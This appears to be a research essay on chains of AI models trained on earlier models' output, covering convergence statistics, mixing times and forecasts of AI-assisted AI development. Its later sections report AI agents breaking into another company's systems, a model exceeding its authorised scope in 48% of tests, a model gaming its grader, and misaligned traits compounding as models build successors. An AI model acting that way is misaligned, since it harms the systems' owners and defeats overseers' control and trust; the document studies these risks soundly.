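| Most common answer is correct | 40% | 46% | 58% | 73% | 89% | 99% |
| Second most common is correct | 35% | 36% | 34% | 25% | 11% | 1% |
| Average over all 100 questions | 36.5% | 38.8% | 40.9% | 39.5% | 34.2% | 30.5% |

Accuracy rises for two rounds and then falls below its starting level. At first, sharpening mainly removes the least likely answer, which is always wrong in this example. Later it also removes the second most likely answer, which is usually right. In the limit, accuracy equals the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was initially correct. If that share had been 70% instead of 30%, the same process would have raised accuracy to 70%.

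A developer cannot tell from the model's own ratings when to stop training, because the model's confidence rises in every round. To find the turning point, the developer needs some questions with known answers, which are outside information.

Training on a majority vote works similarly, but it uses agreement among the model's answers instead of the model's confidence. Shao and colleagues had the starting model answer each training question 64 times and used its most common answer as the label throughout training. For Qwen, this worked almost as well as training on correct labels. They also tested *TTRL*, which takes new votes from the current model as training proceeds. It produced strong gains for Qwen models but often none for other families.

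Updating the votes carries an extra risk, because a small shift towards a wrong answer can change the next vote, which then rewards the shift. A model that gave the same answer to every question would always match its own majority vote and earn the maximum reward. Fixed labels can also teach the model the starting model's mistakes, but the model can't change those labels as it trains.

Self-rating adds no information because the ratings are calculated from the model's own weights. Anyone could compute the final model from the starting model, the prompts and the random numbers used in sampling. The model therefore can't learn a fact this way unless its weights or the prompts already contain it.

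A model can still become more capable in practice. It may rate a good solution highly but rarely write it, because it writes one word at a time and can't easily search all possible solutions. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* calls this hidden knowledge. Sampling many solutions and training on the highest-rated ones stores the results of the search in the weights, so the next model can produce a good solution in a single attempt. The improvement comes from this computation and depends on the ratings being right more often than not.

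### AlphaGo Zero and exact rules

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, is the classic example of a system that improved far beyond its starting point by learning from its own output. It began with random play and used no human games. It searched through possible continuations before each move, and it trained its network to predict the moves this search selected and the winner of each game. It defeated an earlier version of AlphaGo that had started from human games.

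The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero a reward signal that was always correct and did not change as the program learned. They also ensured that there was always some success to learn from, because one of the two copies wins however badly both play. The opponent improved along with the program, which kept the difficulty at a useful level. Like a self-rating model, AlphaGo Zero received no outside information except the rules, but those rules are enough to determine the value of every position, given sufficient computation.

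Yue and colleagues point to two differences between such systems and language models. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player, so a model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. It therefore needs a pretrained prior to produce sensible attempts. The same prior limits what the model tries, because attempts that depart from it are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

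Programs that check proofs or run code can score a language model's answers nearly as strictly as the rules of Go decide a game. But if every attempt at a proof fails, none earns a reward, so the developer still has to supply easier problems or give partial credit.

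## Telling prior from signal after a few generations

Experiments with language models rarely run for more than ten generations, and by then the text may still depend on the seed data as well as on the prior and the judge. To separate these influences, researchers need to run several sets of chains that differ in one respect at a time. Even then, they can't be fully certain from a few generations where a chain will end.

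### Starting from opposite seeds

In the date example, every model gives the day-first format a prior probability of 0.8 and passes on one date. Suppose a researcher who doesn't know this prior starts 100 chains with a month-first model and 100 with a day-first model. On average, the share of day-first models differs between the two groups by 0.532 after one generation, 0.283 after two and 0.151 after three. Each gap is 0.532 times the one before, and this ratio is the convergence rate.

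The rate also gives the limit. If every generation multiplies the distance from the limit by *c*, then two successive values *x*₁ and *x*₂ from one set of chains give

limit = *x*₂ + (*x*₂ − *x*₁) × *c*/(1 − *c*)

The month-first chains have values of 0.374 and 0.573, so the limit is 0.573 + 0.199 × 0.532/0.468, or 0.80. Two generations are enough to recover the prior, at least without sampling noise.

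With 100 chains per seed, the third gap is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, with a standard error of about 0.06. By the fifth generation the gap is only 0.043, and the researcher would need about 1,150 chains per seed to measure it equally well. Most of the information about a fast convergence rate therefore comes from the first few generations.

The second seed also makes the estimate of the limit much more precise. With only the month-first chains, a researcher would have to get *c* from the same two values, and the estimate of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.23. With both sets, a single generation gives 0.374/(1 − 0.532), which is also 0.80 but has a standard error of about 0.05.

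Few developers can afford to train hundreds of models, but a score averaged over thousands of passages varies much less between chains than a yes-or-no outcome does. In the restarted chains of Guo and colleagues, the gap in compositionality between natural and artificial seed text predicted from the first three generations is 0.024 after ten, close to the measured 0.02. A gap that small may be due to chance, since final scores of 0.33 with a random filter and 0.31 without one, also 0.02 apart, did not differ significantly (p = 0.72).

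The shrinking gap suggested that the seeds' influence on the chains was fading, but it wasn't enough to predict that both scores would start to fall after generation 3. The paper's measure of regular verb forms poses a similar problem. In English it rose by 0.020 in the first generation, by 0.025 per generation over the next two, and by 0.030 per generation over the two after that. The formula for the limit works only when the changes shrink, so it doesn't apply here.

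Comparing only the averages of two sets of chains can miss a difference between them, because a set that gives only middling answers can have the same average as one that gives only extreme answers. Researchers can instead use the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets give to any group of outcomes. But chance alone makes this distance positive. With 20 equally likely outcomes and 100 chains per seed, two identical distributions would appear to differ by about 0.25. Researchers can estimate how much of the distance is noise by shuffling the seed labels among the chains and recalculating it.

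### Chains of people with four seeds

Guo and colleagues compare their result with a 2007 experiment in which 288 students learned to predict a position on a slider from the length of a bar. Each student trained on 50 examples and then made 50 predictions without feedback, half of them for new lengths. These predictions became the next student's training examples, but the students did not know this.

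The experiment had four kinds of seed: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs. Eight chains of nine people started from each kind. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line. Three had settled on a falling line, two of them from falling seeds and one from random pairs, and one chain had not settled. Guo and colleagues say that people converged on rising lines "regardless of seed conditions", which is true of most chains but not all.

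The agreement between such different seeds is good evidence that a prior influenced the results, because no judge selected the answers and earlier research had already found that people favour rising lines. It is weaker evidence about the exact long-run distribution. All eight chains with rising seeds ended with a rising line, compared with five or six of those with falling seeds, and eight chains per seed are too few to tell whether that gap is real. If falling lines are part of people's prior, 3 chains out of 32 are compatible with a long-run share of falling lines anywhere from about 2% to 25%.

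It is also unclear what kind of bias the chains revealed. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* suggests in its discussion that rising lines may prevail because people guess them when memory fails, rather than because they are easier to learn. Both biases are part of the prior in the broad sense, but they suggest different remedies. Better recall would reduce guessing without making falling lines easier to learn.

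The same paper found that one person's memory errors resembled each other more than they resembled other people's, so a chain of different people probably mixes several priors. In *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish used a method in which the next trial can go to the same person or to someone else. Chazelle and Wang warn that the line experiment is ruined if one person plays every role, because that person remembers earlier rounds. Prompted chains of language models can avoid this by using a new conversation for each generation, but a continued chain can't, because its weights carry the effects of earlier rounds.

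### Crossing two starting models with two judges

If the gap between seeds closes, either the prior or the judge could have determined the common end point. To find out which, researchers can run all four combinations of two starting models and two judges, with opposite seeds in each, and compare the extrapolated limits.

Suppose model A initially writes three long solutions for every short one, and model B does the reverse. The table shows the long-run share of long solutions in four hypothetical cases.

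| What matters | A, judge 1 | A, judge 2 | B, judge 1 | B, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prior | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Only the signal | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both, independently | 80% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| The prior, but only under judge 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The average difference between A and B measures the effect of the prior, which is 50 percentage points in the first row, 0 in the second and 20 in the third. The average difference between the judges measures the effect of the signal, which is 0, 80 and 40 points in the same rows.

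The last row shows an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the prior depends on the judge. The difference between A and B is 50 points under judge 1 and zero under judge 2, so the average of 25 points would be wrong for both. This could happen if judge 1 checked only the final answer, which leaves the starting model's preference in place, and judge 2 also rewarded short solutions.

Detecting an interaction between the prior and the signal takes four times as many chains as detecting an average effect of the same size. If each of the four limits has a standard error of 5 points, the average effect of the prior or the signal also has a standard error of 5 points, but the interaction has a standard error of 10.

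The choice of scale can also make the prior and the signal appear to interact. Reward training with a fixed anchor multiplies the odds of an output by the same factor for any starting model. If the factor is 4, a model that starts with a probability of 50% rises to 80%, but one that starts at 90% rises only to 97%. The reward seems to affect the first model much more when the change is measured in percentage points, although it multiplies the odds by 4 in both models. Researchers should check both probabilities and odds before concluding that the prior and the signal interact.

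Comparing the text at generation 3 without extrapolating can also mislead. In the summary-length example, judges with the same belief but different strictness eventually lead every model to the same average of 100 words. If a model starts at 110 words, the strictest judge brings it to 100.2 in three rounds, while the most lenient brings it only to about 109. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the judges lead to different limits. The lenient judge's chain has also moved too little to extrapolate from reliably.

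Guo and colleagues ran part of such a design. With the quality filter, compositionality after ten generations was 0.48 for LLaMA-2 and 0.47 for Mistral, compared with 0.31 for LLaMA-2 without a filter. The filter mattered more than the choice between these two models. The prior may still have a substantial effect, since both models learned from large amounts of ordinary text and may have very similar priors. A better test would use starting models known to differ on the trait in question, such as those that Tice and colleagues pretrained with different documents about AI.

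The same approach works for loops that contain two different models. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* compares drift in human chains with the behaviour of AI loops that alternate between text and images. Convergence alone can't show whether the motifs come from the model that writes the descriptions or the one that draws the pictures. Replacing one model at a time would help separate their contributions.

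### Estimating a single generation from many starts

Researchers can sometimes find the limit without running a long chain. They start models from every possible outcome, run one generation, and count how often each outcome leads to each of the others. Suppose models can put the day, the month or the year first in a date, and a researcher trains 100 new models on data from each kind of model.

| Model that wrote the data | Next model puts the day first | Month first | Year first |
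|---|---|---|---|
| Day first | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Month first | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Year first | 20 | 20 | 60 |

In the stationary distribution, the shares D, M and Y must stay the same after another generation:

- D = 0.90D + 0.30M + 0.20Y
- Y = 0.04D + 0.10M + 0.60Y
- D + M + Y = 1

The solution is 72.2% day first, 16.5% month first and 11.3% year first. The convergence rate is the table's second eigenvalue, 0.64. According to Griffiths and Kalish, a chain with finitely many outcomes is ergodic if and only if exactly one eigenvalue has an absolute value of 1.

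Data from later generations can improve the estimate. In the two-format example with 100 chains per seed, counting every switch over three generations reduces the standard error of the limit from 0.05 to about 0.03. The estimate also depends less on freshly seeded models, which may behave differently from models that reached the same format later in a chain.

This method assumes that the label "day first" captures everything about a model that affects the next one. But one day-first model may use the format almost always and another only slightly more often than not. Training a second generation tests the assumption. In the two-format example, the model two generations after a month-first one should be day-first with probability 0.626 × 0.374 + 0.374 × 0.906, or 0.573. If the measured share is clearly different, the labels leave out something that affects later models.

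The switching rates must also stay the same across generations. In the date example, if successive models pass on 3, 5 and 10 dates, the gap between seeds is multiplied by 0.867, 0.959 and 0.998. Solving the table for any one of these generations gives the prior of 0.8. But a chain whose data keep growing fast enough will probably preserve a month-first seed, as Chazelle and Wang showed. The rates can also change in a continued chain, because each generation starts from different weights.

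Rare switches can greatly change the long-run result. Suppose 5 of 100 models trained on month-first data become day first, and none of the 100 trained on day-first data switches. The estimated long-run share of day-first models is then 100%. But zero switches in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and at 3% the long-run share would be only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.03) = 62.5%.

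### How a slow component misleads

The formula for the limit also assumes that the start fades at a single rate. Suppose instead that a score averages two features of the text. Models forget the seed's effect on one feature quickly, at a rate of 0.5, and its effect on the other slowly, at a rate of 0.98. The gap after *n* generations is then

0.5 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ

The gap tends to zero, but extrapolating from generations 1 to 3 would give a limit of 0.45. The gap in these generations is 0.740, 0.605 and 0.533, so it falls by 0.135 and then by 0.072, a ratio of 0.535. If the falls kept shrinking at this ratio, the gap would fall by only another 0.083 in total.

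| Generation | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated gap | 0.533 | 0.474 | 0.451 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| True gap | 0.533 | 0.468 | 0.409 | 0.182 | 0.009 |

Two more generations would not reveal the mistake, because the values still differ by only 0.006. Even at generation 10, the researcher would need roughly 1,000 chains per seed to tell them apart.

One warning sign is the rising ratio of each gap to the one before: 0.740, then 0.818, then 0.881. With a single rate, this ratio would stay constant. But it also rises if part of the gap is permanent or if each generation receives more data, so the rise shows only that the simple formula is wrong.

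Waiting for the chain to level off doesn't solve the problem, because a chain can look flat while it is still drifting. In the example above, the gap changes by less than 0.01 between generations 9 and 10, which would look flat in most experiments. Vats and colleagues track both the distance between successive generations and the distance from the original images, and treat the chain as stationary once both stop changing. If one is flat and the other still changes slowly, they call it a "slow transient". One of their chains, trained on handwritten digits without labels, was still drifting after 100 generations.

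A chain can stabilize and still depend on its starting point. In one experiment, fixed networks with no randomness repeatedly converted pictures of horses and zebras from one animal to the other and back. After up to 200 rounds, the images tended to settle into textures or stripes that depended on the starting picture.

### Why short experiments can't exclude slow change

However long an experiment runs, a component could fade too slowly for it to detect. A gap of 0.45 that shrinks by 0.1% per generation would still be 0.446 after ten generations. No realistic number of chains would distinguish it from a permanent gap, although it eventually disappears. Conversely, a measured gap of zero with a standard error of 0.06 is consistent with a permanent gap of 0.1.

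Statisticians have studied a stricter version of this problem, in which they see only one run of a chain and can't restart it from a state they choose. They want to know the *mixing time*, which is the number of steps until the chain's distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.25 of the stationary distribution, whatever state it started in. In the date example with one date per generation, the mixing time is two generations.

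*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) proves that short runs can be uninformative even when a chain converges quickly. For any method of estimating the convergence rate from ten steps, there is a two-state chain for which the estimate is off by at least 0.125 with a probability of at least 3/8. The difficulty comes from rare states, because a run that never enters one contains no information about how quickly the chain would leave it. With *d* states, the required run length can grow in proportion to *d* log *d* divided by one minus the convergence rate. For ten states and a rate of 0.98, this expression is about 1,150, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

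Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, studied a version of the mixing time that weights each starting point by how often the chain visits it, so rare starting points count for less. They proved that, for the hardest chains, the run needed to estimate this version still grows in proportion to the ordinary mixing time. Halving the permitted relative error makes the required run about four times as long.

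One of their examples shows that a plateau can be misleading. The state is a row of *k* digits, each either +1 or −1. Every step removes the oldest digit and adds a new one that matches it slightly more often than not. Some of the original digits remain until step *k*, so the distance from the stationary distribution stays at 0.5 or more. At step *k* the last original digit is removed, and the distance drops suddenly to a level that depends on how often new digits match the old ones. An observer who stopped before then could easily conclude that the starting state has a permanent effect.

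### What a short experiment can still bound

If the switching rates stay the same, the total variation distance between chains from two seeds cannot increase, as long as the distance covers everything about the models that affects later generations. An upper limit on this distance at generation 5 therefore also applies to every later generation. A difference in a single score, such as formality, can still grow, because two models may write equally formal text now but differ in ways that affect formality later.

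In the example with the slow component, we can also put a lower limit on the gap if we assume that it is a sum of positive parts, each shrinking at its own constant rate. The ratio of each gap to the previous one then can't fall. That ratio was 0.881 between generations 2 and 3, so the gap at generation 10 must be between 0.533 × 0.881⁷, or 0.22, and 0.533. The true value of 0.409 is within this range, but the experiment barely constrains the final gap, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.533. The lower limit doesn't hold for chains like the row of digits, whose distance falls suddenly after a long plateau.

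Hsu and colleagues point out that the problem becomes much easier if researchers can restart a chain from any state they choose. AI developers can often do this by choosing the training data. They can then measure *contraction*, which *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) uses in place of eigenvalues. In the three-format table, the models trained on day-first and year-first data differ most, with a total variation distance of 0.70 after one generation. Any two starting states can therefore lead to a difference of at most 0.70ⁿ after *n* generations, or 0.03 after ten. If the true distance could be 0.80 because of sampling error, the limit after ten generations is 0.11.

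This bound excludes slow components only among the outcomes in the table. If every seed was in English, the experiment can't show that chains started in French would stay in French. Researchers can never test every possible start with a language model, so they should say which differences their seeds covered.

### Controls for further training and accumulated weights

The chains also need a control for the effect of training itself, such as the matching chain that Gupte and colleagues trained on real text. They define damage as the difference between the two chains at the same generation, so damage is zero at the start.

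Their comparison changes two things at once, because real text contains no model output and also provides a fresh training signal. A third set of chains could separate the two effects by training every generation on new text from the original model. If these models deteriorated as much as those in the ordinary chains, the cause would be model-written text in general. Any additional damage in the ordinary chains would come from training each model on the previous model's output.

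Running restarted and continued chains side by side tests whether changes build up in the weights, as they did in Roe and colleagues' preference training. But the fifth model in a continued chain has had five times as much training as a restarted one. Giving some restarted models that much training would show whether the extra training explains any difference between the chains.

Testing whether pretrained weights still influence a continued chain requires comparing chains with the same seed data and different initial weights. Varying the seed data alone can't show this. If the gap between the chains closes, the initial weights affected only where they started. If the gap persists, the original prior may have a lasting effect, or its effect may be fading too slowly to notice.

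### Removing or reversing the signal

Removing the judge partway through a chain shows whether the judge's effect lasts without it. In the spelling example, 75% of chains use American spelling in the long run without a judge, and about 94% do when a judge discards most British text. Suppose all chains start with American spelling and the researcher removes the judge after five generations. The expected share then falls from 95% to 87%, 82% and 79% over the next three generations. Extrapolating from these values gives 75%, the long-run share without a judge.

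If the share had stayed at 95%, the judge might have moved the chains into a state they can't leave, or they might just be slow to return. Reversing the signal can help distinguish these cases, because it pushes the chains back rather than leaving them to return on their own.

In the two-answer example with a moving anchor, five rounds of reward raise the better answer from 1% to 60%. Five rounds with the reward reversed bring it back to exactly 1%, and with unlimited samples, reversing the reward can undo any number of rounds. After 20 rounds, however, the other answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 million, so a batch of 10,000 outputs has a 0.2% chance of containing it. Reversing the reward this late can fail because a batch usually contains no example of the other answer to select.

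Vats and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Bohacek and Farid, who retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures for five rounds. Faces became badly distorted, even when 97% of the training images were real. Five further passes through only real images restored most of the match between pictures and prompts and some of the image quality, but visible flaws remained. The damage was therefore at least partly reversible, and only longer training on real images could show whether the remaining flaws were permanent.

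## Forecasting AI development when each generation learns differently

The theorems about priors and judges describe loops that repeat the same step, but commercial developers change the step every time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its alignment standards and built a new test of whether a model stays within its given scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The training methods, standards and tests all changed between the two models, so GPT-6 Astra came from a different loop, and any limit the old loop was approaching need not apply to it.

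Capabilities also keep growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete at about four months, and a length that keeps doubling has no stationary distribution.

### A chain with no limit can still forget its start

Suppose two teams take turns training the models in the date example. The first team's models give the day-first format a prior probability of 0.8, and the second team's models give it 0.2. Each model still passes on one date, which matches its own format 90% of the time. The table shows the probability that the current model puts the day first.

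| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of the current model | – | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chain starts month first | 0 | 0.374 | 0.293 | 0.530 | 0.376 | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.408 |
| Chain starts day first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.576 | 0.681 | 0.456 | 0.617 | 0.594 | 0.409 |

The probability keeps alternating between about 0.59 and 0.41, so no distribution stays the same from one generation to the next. But the two rows become almost identical, which means the chain's starting state eventually has almost no effect on the probability.

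With these two priors, every generation follows the rule

new share = 0.468 × the learner's prior + 0.532 × old share

The latest learner's prior therefore has a weight of 47%, the one before it 25%, and the one before that 13%. If a chain had run for 50 generations with priors of 0.8, three more learners with priors of 0.2 would lower the share of day-first models from 0.80 to 0.29. A forecaster needs to know about the last few learners, because the first 50 hardly affect the outcome.

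### Measuring how fast a changing chain forgets

A single convergence rate no longer describes such a chain, but each generation has its own *contraction coefficient*, calculated like the 0.70 for the three date formats:

δ = the largest total variation distance between T(· | *h*) and T(· | *h*′), over all pairs of hypotheses *h* and *h*′

Here T(· | *h*) is the distribution over the next model's hypotheses when its predecessor held *h*. After *n* generations, the distance between chains from any two starts is at most

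δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δₙ

In the example with two teams, every coefficient is 0.532. When coefficients differ between generations, a single low one can have a large effect. Five generations with coefficients of 0.95 leave up to 77% of the initial difference, and a sixth with a coefficient of 0.2 reduces this to 15%. A developer might cause such a drop by pretraining a new model mostly on fresh human data and replacing the old judge.

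The influence of the chain's starting point disappears over time if the product of the coefficients tends to zero. The product may not tend to zero even when every coefficient is below 1. With coefficients of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, it never falls below 1/2, so in a chain with two outcomes, half of the starting point's influence would last forever.

The calculation assumes that the sequence of learners does not depend on what earlier models do. If a model helps to design its successor, its traits can affect the successor's prior as well as its training data, and the influence of the starting model may last longer.

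### What counts as a generation

Forgetting matters to forecasters only if it happens before the forecast date, so they have to compare the half-life with the number of generations until then. Strictly, a new generation begins when developers train a model on data or judgements from an earlier one. Companies rarely disclose this in full, so forecasters have to use release dates as a rough substitute.

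Anthropic gives test results for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led an independent index of model performance by mid-November 2026. These leading Claude models are six, five and seven months apart. The intervals skip versions such as Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which may also have supplied training data.

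Other ways of counting give much shorter intervals. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra 76 days later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. That is roughly one every five or six weeks. A released model may not count as a generation if it is only a variant of an earlier model, but an unreleased one can if it writes data for the next.

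The next table applies these intervals to a forecast for May 2029, 30 months after November 2026. It shows how much of the starting point's influence would remain for three possible half-lives, measured in generations.

| How generations are counted | Generations by May 2029 | Half-life 2 | Half-life 7 | Half-life 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Claude models, every 6 months | 5 | 18% | 61% | 89% |
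| Named releases, every 76 days | 12 | 2% | 30% | 76% |
| Internal training runs, every 5 to 6 weeks | about 24 | under 0.1% | 9% | 57% |

With a half-life of 7 generations, 61% of the starting point's influence remains after five generations. Suppose a trait now appears in 10% of answers and would eventually settle at 50% if the current training loop never changed. After five generations it would appear in about 26%. A forecast of 50%, the correct limit, would be off by about 24 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would be off by about 16.

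The half-life of traits in a commercial model line is unknown. In the restarted chains of Guo and colleagues, the gap between two kinds of seed text shrank by about 16% per generation, which implies a half-life of about four generations. That figure is for one property of text under one training method, and other traits can fade at different rates.

### How much AI research models now do

How much earlier models influence later ones depends partly on how much of the research the earlier models do. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that rates automation on a six-level scale. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of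 the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area measured.

Claude also produced the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will overstate it. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level, if the rating method stayed the same.

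OpenAI measures the effort and success of its agents instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Running time is a poor measure of usefulness, since an agent can spend hours on something that fails. The November edition estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae, citing the same report, notes that part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

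METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks checking some of Anthropic's figures by examining the company's data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat self-reported productivity as a measure of how fast AI is improving.

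The estimate of 1.9 also depends on the method. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Readers can't fully check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts this drawback but argues that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

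In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But unlike Anthropic, METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

None of these figures measures how much training data models write. The closest evidence concerns environments, the tasks and automatic graders that developers use in reward training. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 29% of assignments to build environments for training and evaluation, compared with 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). So people probably still do or correct much of the work that creates the training signal.

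### What people and the outside world still supply

People at OpenAI also set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a model. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in OpenAI's September figures, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

AI may be starting to contribute ideas to its own development. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports that they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that one researcher credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

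An experiment at Anthropic shows that a small human contribution can matter a lot. The researchers asked Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The score was an imperfect guide to what the researchers wanted, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

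Models already do some of the judging. At Anthropic, one Claude model decides whether another's coding session succeeded, and an automated reviewer reads proposed code before it enters the company's software. According to Raj, monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to people. This monitoring may not be a training signal, but it suggests how little agent activity people can inspect. Running the code and timing any claimed speed-up can still catch some mistakes without human review.

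### The case that models converge because they fit one world

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks improve, their representations become more alike because they are all learning about the same reality. A representation is the set of numbers a network uses to encode an input, such as a picture or a sentence.

They argue that many representations are good enough for one task but far fewer are good enough for thousands at once, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to express one of those few. If networks are also biased toward simple solutions, different networks will tend to learn the same representation.

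One test used captioned pictures to check whether pictures that a vision model placed close together had captions that a language model also placed close together. Agreement with the vision models was higher for better language models, but still far from complete.

Later tests gave mixed support. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the representations of different text models without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the models had nothing in common. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models, but much of the apparent similarity in overall structure disappeared.

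The hypothesis implies that, for a chain of models, the world acts as a training signal that every developer shares. Different starting models should then become more alike as long as each generation learns from real data or has to succeed at real tasks.

The abilities of leading models have become similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March 2026. A lead of 25 points means winning about 54% of comparisons. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis because two models can win equally often with very different representations, and companies that copy each other's methods or train for the same voters would also get similar ratings.

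The argument is even weaker for values. Two models can have the same information about a user's health, and one may flatter the user while the other gives an unwelcome warning. Even a model that accurately represents what people value may not act on it. In the date example, British and American documents refer to the same days, and nothing about those days determines whether the day or the month comes first.

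### The case that models inherit and lock in early traits

Anthropic says the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. It also describes another possible future, in which models discover better alignment methods than people have.

The best argument for lock-in is that a model involved in research can do more to influence its successor than write training text. It can also choose data, write instructions, build graders and interpret results, and each of these can favour models like itself.

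The date example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a day-first model gives its successor a prior of 0.8 for day first, a month-first model gives its successor a prior of 0.2, and each model still passes on a single date. The convergence rate rises from 0.532 to 0.813, and the half-life from about 1 generation to more than 3. With priors of 0.99 and 0.01, the half-life is about 37 generations. The starting model's influence still fades away eventually, but far too late to matter for most forecasts.

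Experiments so far give only limited support for lock-in. The traits that Roe and colleagues seeded rarely grew without preference training, but the differences that Tice and colleagues created in pretraining survived a round of safety training. None of these models designed its successor, so the experiments did not test the route by which lock-in seems most likely.

People currently restrict that route by controlling research priorities. The restriction would weaken if they approved most of a model's proposals without examining them, even if they formally remained in charge.

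### The case that models follow whatever is rewarded

When developers replace an old standard with a new one, the models should begin to follow the new one. This expectation rests mainly on theorems by Yi and colleagues and by Ferbach and colleagues, in which a judge's repeated choices outweigh the model's starting point.

The fall from 48% to 0% in OpenAI's test fits this expectation, because OpenAI had changed its standards in response to the problem the test measures. The result is weaker evidence about the model's values in general, since OpenAI built the test itself and GPT-6 Astra may have learned to stay within scope only in situations like those tested.

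A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, illustrates the concern. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. He considers it highly intelligent but poor at working out what people want from it. This is one writer's assessment rather than a controlled experiment, but it is what we would expect if training rewarded the approval of a grader that could not reliably recognise the user's intention.

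Reward is also only a partial explanation, because some choices depend on the prior. If the judge is itself a product of earlier models, training on its reward still preserves something from those models.

### What each view predicts for capabilities and values

The three expectations differ more about values than about capabilities.

| Expectation | Capabilities | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Models fit one world | Leading models acquire similar knowledge and skills, whatever their starting points | Models know similar things about human values, but may act on different ones |
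| Models lock in early traits | Model families keep distinctive strengths and blind spots | Early tendencies persist or grow, and differ between families |
| Models follow rewards | Skills improve fastest where success is easy to check | Models pursue what their judges approve, including the judges' mistakes |

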